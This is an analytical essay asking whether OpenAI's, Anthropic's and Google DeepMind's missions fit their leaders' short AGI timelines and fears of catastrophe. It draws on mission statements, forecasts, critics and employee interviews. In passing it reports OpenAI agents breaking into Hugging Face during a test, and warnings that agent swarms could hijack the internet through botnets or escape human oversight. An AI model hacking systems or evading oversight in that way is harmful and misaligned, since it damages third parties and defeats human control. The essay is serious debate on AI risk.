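# AGI Timelines and the Missions of Frontier AI Labs: Are They Consistent?

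## What the labs say they are for and when they expect AGI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three say they exist to make advanced AI good for humanity. Their leaders also expect AI to match or overtake people at most mental work within a few years, and several have said publicly that the result could be a catastrophe. Outside critics have long asked how those beliefs and that purpose fit with the decision to keep building, and some of the labs' own staff now openly ask the same question. Answering it requires an accurate account of what the labs have promised and what their leaders believe, and the public record on both is more complicated than the usual one-line summaries.

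Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over a range of years rather than a single date. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess comparison to explain why alignment might get harder as AI improves. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Similarly, people checking the work of a system much more competent than themselves may not notice in time if its goals conflict with theirs.

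The labs define AGI differently, so two leaders who name the same year may be predicting different events. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed Einstein Test, which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system could presumably do most paid work and still fail that test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, he asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses, each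 much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. That is closer to superintelligence than to OpenAI's AGI.

### The missions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its Charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. But the Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. It expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first.

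Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions (the usual meaning of "transformative AI"), "but we aren't confident it will go well". They said they might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but had to prepare for what they expected rather than what they hoped for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later put the company's purpose in a more measurable form. It describes a theory on which Anthropic helps the world get AI's benefits and reduces risk across the whole industry, so that the overall danger is lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Because the theory depends on that comparison, it could be false even if every model Anthropic builds is safe.

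DeepMind started in 2010 with the aim of building general AI systems, and Google later merged it with its other AI lab, Google Brain. Google DeepMind's page for *Finding humour in AI* gives the current mission statement: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere on its site, the lab describes AGI as a potential driver of one of history's greatest transformations. Hassabis led the lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

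These statements commit the labs to different things, despite sounding similar. Google DeepMind's mission is to *build*, so if the lab stopped building, even for good reasons, it would no longer be doing what its mission literally says. OpenAI's is to *ensure* an outcome, which it could in principle pursue by building, helping someone else build, or holding back. Anthropic's founders gave a reason for concern and a bet about how to respond to it, and the concern would remain even if the bet looked bad. A charge of inconsistency therefore means something different for each company.

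### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI's mission also has the best-documented history, because American non-profits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return. Simon Willison, a software developer, collected the statements from the returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use the wording to judge whether a non-profit is sticking to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption.

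In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way would best serve humanity as a whole, without pressure to earn a financial return. It wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, spread the benefits widely, and share its plans openly as part of a larger community. OpenAI dropped the part about community and openness in 2018, and "as a whole" in 2020. The change in the 2021 tax return was bigger, though easy to miss. OpenAI now aimed to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" rather than advance digital intelligence, and to develop and deploy safe AI itself rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added "safely", so that its AI would be AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it made no changes in 2023.

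In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI deleted almost all of its mission statement, leaving a single sentence that says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The deleted text included every mention of safety and the line about financial return.

Willison suggests, somewhat wryly, that the company could now get on with making money. The deletion is real, and it was convenient for the company. Still, the surviving sentence is nearly word for word the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, so in 2024 OpenAI stopped telling the tax authority the rest rather than adopting a laxer purpose. Safety is also still implied in one sense, since it's hard to see how an unsafe AGI could benefit all of humanity. But OpenAI gave up safety as a separate standard, one that a regulator could hold it to *before* anyone knows how AGI turns out. For a company that expects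 AGI soon, that loss seems to me more serious than the small change in wording suggests.

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the term AGI only twice, while the much shorter Charter uses it twelve times. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that OpenAI cares less about AGI than it did, and *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) described a move away from long-term risk and towards power and prosperity. Both are right about the emphasis, and Desmarais is right that the new text omits the promise to step aside for a safer project. But she overstates the change when she calls the text a new mission statement, because Altman kept the sentence that states the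 mission.

A word count is also a poor guide to what OpenAI expects. Altman's principles aim to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible and warn about a few companies controlling superintelligence. Desmarais also quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", so he may have come to distrust the term. By September, he and his colleagues were less reluctant to use it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra.

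Altman wrote in the principles that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", a few paragraphs after restating a mission to ensure that kind of outcome. The two statements are compatible if "ensure" means "do our part to bring about", but that is a weaker promise than most readers would take from the mission sentence.

### When they expect AGI

Hassabis has given the clearest dates, and they have moved closer. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, traces the change. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. Two months later, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, and predicted ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. By October he said two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer", he said. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier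 figures, but some of the other figures she mentions are longer, which would make the change larger.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, is known for forecasting about even odds of AGI by 2028. He first made this forecast long before today's language models existed, and Hassabis's predicted range has since moved closer to 2028.

The dates in Amodei's forecast have hardly changed. At Davos in January 2025, by Kanchwala's account, he expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. A year later he wrote that AI might outdo every human being at everything in as little as one to two years. Both windows run from early 2027 to early 2028, but the second forecast describes a stronger system. He also made the general forecast conditional on progress continuing on its exponential path, which he called "not certain". In September 2026, he added in *We Must Pace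 the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement.

Altman's timeline is harder to determine. In July 2026 he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On a podcast released on December 6 he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. It has no agreed, measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, which would explain how Altman could say in July that it had arrived and in December that it was still ahead. His remarks show that he thinks an enormous change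 is close, but they are nearly useless as forecasts because no event would clearly refute them.

Lab leaders have products to sell and money to raise, so it helps to look at outside forecasts too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario is one detailed story rather than a probability distribution, and it depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research, which Amodei says has now begun.

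On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AGI is decades away and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of progress driven by AI improving AI. Erdil said this before the speed-up that Amodei described in September 2026, which counts against Erdil's view if the speed-up lasts. Even if Erdil is right, a company would still have to plan for the chance that the lab leaders' shorter timelines are correct.

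### How dangerous they think it is

Amodei gave the best-known estimate in a 2023 interview, a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This covers more than human extinction, though people often repeat it as his probability of extinction. A catastrophe on that scale could leave most people alive, and he did not limit it to AI escaping human control, so a war or engineered plague made possible by AI would presumably count. He also gave no deadline. The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence.

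In the same collection, Legg was asked for the probability of human extinction "within a year of something like human-level AI" and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". By giving a tenfold range, he was in effect saying that he didn't know. He also answered in 2011, before the current kind of AI existed, so it would be a mistake to treat this as his view in 2026.

It would also be a mistake to treat 10 to 25 percent as Amodei's current view. In November 2026 he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". This does not contradict the older estimate, which can be read as a guess about how well people will choose. But it changes what follows from the estimate, because a 10 to 25 percent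 risk that careful builders can reduce calls for different conduct than one that nobody can influence.

Anthropic as a company declined to give a number in 2023. It wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, that signs of the worst case "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that people should act as if they might be facing the worst case until they have good evidence otherwise.

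The statements from late 2026 mostly warn of smaller and more immediate dangers. Amodei's September essay came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would fall far short of ending civilization, but he expected the scale of possible damage to keep growing if capabilities ran ahead of safeguards. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis warned in October of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their standards.

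OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. In December 2026 he said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", and that governments would need to limit how far and how fast it goes, but he put no figure on the danger. Some lab employees are blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

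The charge of inconsistency therefore rests on three things the labs and their leaders have said publicly. The labs' missions promise to benefit humanity. Their leaders expect AGI soon, and those who give dates put it between about 2027 and 2029. The leaders also think AGI may be catastrophic, although few of them estimate the probability and the most quoted estimates are years old.

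## How belief in near AGI can conflict with the mission

A lab can promise that AGI will go well, expect it within a few years and fear a catastrophe, all without having done anything wrong. To turn those beliefs into an accusation, a critic has to add something about what the lab's own work does and why that matters. Spelled out, the charge is:

1. The lab exists to make AGI beneficial to humanity.
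2. It expects AGI soon.
3. It thinks AGI may be catastrophic and does not know how to prevent that.
4. Its work brings AGI closer.
5. Bringing AGI closer before anyone knows how to prevent a catastrophe makes a good outcome less likely, unless some further reason outweighs this.

Therefore the lab is doing what its mission forbids, unless it has such a reason.

Anthropic has conceded much of this argument. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, it wrote that time was short and that very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether our political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. In November, he admitted that a company that is ahead "accelerates the field".

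Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks OpenAI affects the world almost entirely through its capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more capable, and that this effect is "robustly negative". He thinks the same of DeepMind, according to *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. The charge that a lab is acting against its mission doesn't require a claim this strong. Even if the lab's safety research does a lot of good, the question is whether it does enough to make up for the acceleration.

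### Where the replies attack

Amodei's main reply is that AI could be catastrophic, but he thinks careful builders can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. But by competing at the frontier, it also pushes those rivals to go faster. The benefit outweighs the harm only if the copied practices are good enough, and Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about whether known methods, applied with care, can control very capable AI.

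People who argue that someone else would build AGI anyway are denying that the lab's work brings AGI closer, or at least much closer. They usually add that a careful lab should get there before a careless one. Those who argue from AGI's benefits accept every premise but weigh the benefits against the risks. Those who argue that safety research needs frontier models also accept every premise and weigh a benefit against the risks, but they use the admission that nobody knows how to prevent a catastrophe as a reason to build the most capable systems, so that researchers can study them.

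OpenAI once argued against the remaining premise, that bringing AGI closer is bad. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many of its people thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. OpenAI thought that if AGI came early, it would have less spare computing power to expand into, so the takeoff should be more gradual. It also thought coordination would be easier. A commenter quoted this argument under *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

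This is a serious argument, but it is a reason to want short timelines only if they lead to a slow takeoff. If Amodei is right that AI progress has sped up sharply because AI now helps to build its successors, the world may be getting short timelines and a fast takeoff. The labs' spending has also helped to pay for the computing power that was supposed to be scarce.

### Four meanings of "inconsistent"

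People who call a lab inconsistent may mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others: its statements contradict each other, building AGI is a poor way to achieve its stated goal, it doesn't believe what it says, or it could not justify its conduct to the people it puts at risk.

The accusation of contradiction mostly fails. A mission to make AGI go well presupposes an expectation of AGI, since people who thought AGI impossible would have no reason to adopt the mission. Believing that AGI is dangerous is another reason to adopt it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the company is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but write, "We don't think this is a contradiction". They call it a calculated bet that, *if* powerful AI is coming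 regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier.

They are right that a bet is not a contradiction. A lab would contradict itself only if it said something stronger, for instance that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely control it. Critics make this claim, for example in AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), but it is not part of any lab's mission. Google DeepMind does promise to build AI *responsibly*, so if its leaders concluded that nobody could yet build AGI responsibly, they would break that promise by continuing to build it.

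Whether building AGI is a poor means to a lab's mission depends on how the risk if the lab builds compares with the risk if it doesn't. Suppose a lab's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if they build and 25 percent if they don't. By their own estimates, building reduces the danger. If they instead think the chance is 2 percent if they build and 1 percent if they don't, they are working against their mission. So a chief executive's estimate of the risk from building can't alone show whether the lab is acting against its mission. The comparison also has to cover the lab's other options, such as building more slowly, which could be better than its current pace even if stopping would be worse. In September Amodei described Anthropic's approach as a middle way between not building, which would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and building too fast, which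 he called reckless.

Critics can also still suspect that the leaders are insincere, but that suspicion is hard to combine with the complaint about means. An executive who doesn't really believe that AGI could kill everyone isn't being foolish by building it, though the warnings were dishonest. A critic can reasonably say that the executive must be either foolish or dishonest, but it is harder to make both charges about the same belief.

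The moral complaint against the labs does not depend on whether their leaders are sincere. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbor, Tom, who runs chemistry experiments in his apartment. Tom says his latest one might help cure cancer or blow up the building. The narrator calls the police, and would be right to do so even if Tom turned out to be lying or deluded. The essayist is skeptical that AGI will kill everyone, but objects that the labs' leaders say it might and carry on anyway. The essayist argues that they should either show that their systems are completely safe or stop.

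"Completely safe" is too high a bar for any technology, but the story would work as well with a lower one. The bigger problem with the analogy is that Tom is alone. If five other tenants were running the same experiment less carefully, the police should still shut down all six, but it would no longer be obvious that Tom should quit while the others carried on. The analogy is therefore a strong argument for outside control of the labs, but a weaker one for a single lab to leave the field by itself. AI Frontiers draws roughly this conclusion, objecting that the companies act as though everyone else had authorized them, when the decision to develop AGI ought to be collective.

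A lab can't fully answer this by showing that it makes the world safer. Tom's neighbors might accept that he is the most careful chemist in the building and still want a say. Amodei's call for legislation is a partial answer, since he is asking governments to limit companies like his. But his company is building AI in the meantime, and the public hasn't agreed to the risk.

### What shorter timelines change

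Three labs could share the same mission and fear of catastrophe, while one expects AGI in thirty years, one in five and one in two.

A lab that expects AGI in thirty years has the weakest excuse for hurrying, because researchers would have decades to work on alignment and governments would have decades to write laws. The lab could also delay AGI substantially by leaving the field. If its departure made the remaining work take 5 percent longer (an invented figure), AGI would arrive a year and a half later. The same 5 percent would add three months to a five-year timeline and about five weeks to a two-year timeline.

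The assumption that one lab can slow the field was also more plausible when the field was young. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues that new labs would not automatically replace the current ones, because believers in AGI founded the current labs when the subject was close to taboo and other work looked more profitable. This is a good point about the 2010s, but it is weaker now that AGI attracts enormous investment. Meta's chief executive and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek have both announced that they intend to build AGI, as AI Frontiers notes, so some of the replacements already exist.

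One drawback of thirty years of warning is that researchers may learn little from early models about the dangerous ones. Amodei says this is why a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" by comparison, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the best time to slow down is between the first models worth studying and the first that could do irreparable harm. That window may be short, and it coincides with the fiercest competition. His argument applies better to technical research than to politics, though. Legislators didn't need deceptive models to start designing a regulator, and Amodei counts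 time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

Anthropic's own experience suggests that five years is not enough time for a serious effort. In February 2026, two and a half years after publishing its first safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that government action had been slow and that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level in the US. A lab that expects AGI in five years would have used half its time by then. Gathering evidence is also slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce, and found that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

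These problems are worse for the two-year lab, which expects AGI in less time than those two and a half years. It has to rely mostly on existing safety methods and institutions, which makes building AGI look more reckless. But its rivals are close behind, so leaving would barely change the date, and the lab can say with more justification that AGI is coming whatever it does.

If a lab closes, that might change who builds AGI first. When AGI is thirty years away, nobody can guess which company or country will build it, and today's lead means little. If it is only two years away, one of a handful of existing labs will probably build it, and if the most careful one closes, a less careful one may take its place. How much this matters depends on whether the lab was likely to be first, whether it really is more careful, and where its researchers go after it closes.

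Shorter timelines therefore affect each part of the charge differently. They have no bearing on whether the lab's statements contradict each other. On the question of means, they strengthen both the case against the lab and the case for it. They make sincerity easier to test, because people who expect AGI in two years should be visibly preparing for it now. They also make the moral complaint clearly more serious, because a lab that expects AGI in two years can't tell the public, as one that expects it in thirty can, that society will have decided what it wants long before AGI arrives.

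### The 2023 demand for reasons

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* makes a very short case for what a lab should do about all this. Three big labs said they cared about alignment and that misaligned AI might threaten humanity's existence, but they kept trying to build AGI. They admitted that they didn't know how to make it safe. Their best plan was to hand the problem to another AI. The author thought that continuing was "a very bad idea", but listed four reasons that could make it more reasonable:

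- The lab thinks it is better to build AGI first than to let a less safety-focused lab do so.
- It worries about "multi-polar scenarios", in which several powerful AIs or their owners compete.
- It worries about competition from other countries, specifically China.
- It thinks researchers need big models to learn how to align bigger ones, and something else means that those bigger models are coming soon.

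The last of these reasons, studying current models to prepare for future ones, is urgent only if those models are coming, and people usually expect them because rivals are building them. If every rival stopped, this reason would mostly lapse, along with the two about less careful labs and foreign competitors. The worry about many competing powers is different, and it is awkward to state in public because the obvious remedy is for one lab to win by a wide margin. Altman's 2026 principles warn against nearly that outcome.

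The post includes a model statement for labs rather than a demand that they stop. In it, a lab would say that it is trying to build AGI, that this could cause human extinction, and that it wishes it didn't have to. The lab would describe the situation that forces it to build AGI, claim that doing so reduces the chance of extinction, and promise to "strongly consider stopping" if it noticed certain "specific, verifiable observations about the world". The post argues that labs that don't make such a statement shouldn't be surprised when people think them reckless.

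Some commenters worried that a lab that officially announced a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people might lose business or attract regulators, while a rival that dismissed the risk would be unaffected. Another replied that Amodei had already given alarming estimates in interviews without much harm to Anthropic. A deeper objection was that the labs may not *wish* they didn't have to build AGI. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of AI's benefits, so he could not honestly sign the model statement as written. But a lab that is eager to build AGI isn't excused from the rest of the demand, because it can still say what would change its mind.

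A later reviewer on the forum judged that no lab had complied, and that Anthropic's 2023 *Core views* did not count. Anthropic has since come closest. It openly calls its work a bet and says what the bet depends on. Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building AI safely is possible. He adds about the third reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This stopping condition depends on Anthropic's beliefs, and he doesn't say which observations would change them.

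Anthropic's safety policy is more specific. It originally committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as giving up on hard commitments. But an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which the company has since revised, comes surprisingly close to what the post had asked for. If Anthropic had a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that level had good safety measures, it would delay until its own measures matched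 theirs. Each promise removes one of the excuses the post identified.

The difficulty is in the word "verifiable", because Anthropic warned in the same appendix that it would often lack the information to tell whether these scenarios applied. Even its own capabilities are hard to assess. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met a threshold of the second kind, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's overall progress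 and the earlier statement was about a single model.

METR, an independent evaluator with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, could not settle the matter for earlier models either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public lacks METR's access, so it has little chance of checking.

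Anthropic has also shown that it will accept some delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could grow if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The delay is a real sacrifice, but again Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied.

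According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's first one. Such frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, but they don't specify what would have to change in the world for the lab to stop trying to build AGI, which was the question in the post. No lab has fully answered it, though an answer could be short. A lab that is building AGI because of its rivals could name an agreement, and a way of checking it, that would lead it to stop. If a lab is building AGI because it thinks AGI can be made safe, it could name in advance the test results that would prove it wrong.

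## Whether the labs believe what they say

Many critics suspect that lab leaders don't really expect AGI soon, or don't fear it. They argue that talk of near and dangerous AGI helps the labs sell products, raise money and delay regulation. Other critics accept that the leaders are sincere but object to the belief itself, which they compare to a religion. People often make both accusations at once, but the two are hard to reconcile, since leaders can't be faulted for holding a belief they don't hold.

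### The case that it is marketing

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the first accusation bluntly. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them abided by it. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which threatened profits. According to AlgorithmWatch, warnings about the future made present harms look small and let the companies argue that only they could control the technology.

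AlgorithmWatch points out that even the nuclear industry always minimized the risks of its reactors. But the comparison also supports the conclusion that the labs are sincere. Companies normally play down the dangers of their products because customers and regulators punish them for selling dangerous ones. A company that advertises the danger has either found an unusual way to profit from it or believes what it says.

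The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, makes a more detailed case. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate because he thought people would fail to coordinate on climate change anyway and AGI had the best chance of solving it. AI Now argues that promoters of AGI don't have to show how it would solve a problem, as people who promised technical fixes in the past did, because AGI will by definition do what current systems can't. Investors keep paying for computing power, and governments have an excuse to wait. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

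AI Now's evidence is uneven. It says AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but the forecasts in its own notes range from about two years to ten. It also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That was a good reason for doubt at the time, though AI has improved sharply since late 2025, as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* notes. The survey also doesn't show whether the labs believe what they say, because people can sincerely hold a minority view.

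AI Now mainly asks, though, whose interests AGI talk serves, and its answer could be correct even if every executive is sincere. The claim that AGI will fix the climate can shut down an argument about data centers whether or not the executive who makes it is sincere.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes a theory of how such talk lasts for years without anyone refuting it. Ordinary hype fades when a product falls short of people's inflated expectations. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now. It also helps if the technology is vague. If a promised kind of insulin fails, everyone can see it, but promoters of a general technology can move on to another use. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined technologies that people treat as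 near-facts because they come from scientists and engineers. The paper argues that these fictions keep investors interested, and that the investment then makes the fictions more believable.

The paper is theoretical, and its evidence consists of statements and documents from AGI's promoters. Altman's remarks about the singularity fit its theory well, but the forecasts of Hassabis and Amodei fit much less well. Someone who wanted to make an uncheckable promise would hardly choose 2027 or 2029, and the first of Amodei's windows opens within weeks. They could still avoid being proved wrong by redefining AGI when the date arrives. But the theory doesn't require anyone to lie, because a sociotechnical fiction works best when the people spreading it don't recognize it as fiction.

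### The case that it is ideology

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks the labs believe their own claims far too strongly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up equity, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Newport wrote an essay the next day. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and without the usual safeguards. Newport says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", but continue because of a "technological salvation ideology", a term he takes from the writer Adam Becker. He says Altman, Amodei and many of their employees hope to summon a superintelligence that will either heal the world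 or destroy it.

Newport calls this a guess. He argues that the companies are acting against their commercial interest and so must have another motive, but he gives no figures to support the claim about revenue. Customers will presumably pay for agents that can work unsupervised for days, and many of the skills involved are the same. The hacking tools also have a simpler explanation, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and a lab that wants to know whether its model can hack has to give it the means to try. Doing so could be reckless even if the lab has no religious motive.

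He also calls the ideology anti-humanist. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent time in Silicon Valley's AI circles, has met someone who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do. But Qureshi quotes her as saying she doesn't think this belief is common within the labs.

If Newport is right, the charge that the labs' claims are marketing is mostly wrong, because the labs he describes are spending money on something customers don't want. His theory also leaves open whether the belief is true, since people can hope for salvation from a technology that really is coming.

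### Evidence that the fear is real

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, released video interviews in September 2026 with twelve current and former employees of the three labs. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, said it was at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The interviewees said their fears were sincere and that the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

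Palisade is also an advocacy group. It agrees that the companies are "gambling with our lives", and *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the group was still looking for a skeptic willing to go on camera. Twelve people who agreed to appear in its videos can't show how common their fears are, but they are better evidence against the claim that *nobody* in the labs believes what they say. Current employees who say that their industry may kill everyone risk their standing at work and have little obvious to gain. Former employees have more mixed incentives. Irving, for instance, is now chief scientist of an AI nonprofit, whose work may depend on people taking the danger seriously.

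One interview bears directly on the marketing charge. Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that when he joined, talking publicly about possible human extinction "wasn't permitted by anyone at any level of the organization". Herbst remarks that marketing departments rarely ban their most effective message. This is one person's recollection, and it covers only a lab whose parent company was already rich and didn't need a frightening story to attract investors. Any such ban was over by April 2025, when, as Nolan (2025) reported, DeepMind said in a paper that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity".

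Other accounts suggest that DeepMind preferred good news. A former communications executive who shaped its public messaging after ChatGPT's release told TIME that he "only told half the story", meaning the optimistic half. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 current staff were protesting against legally binding limits on what they could say about AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it doesn't apply its ban on criticism to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts. If such limits affect what people say, the public record probably understates how worried they are.

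Most leaders of the biggest technology companies have played down fears about AI, though they would have reason to spread them if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Exceptions include Musk and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction.

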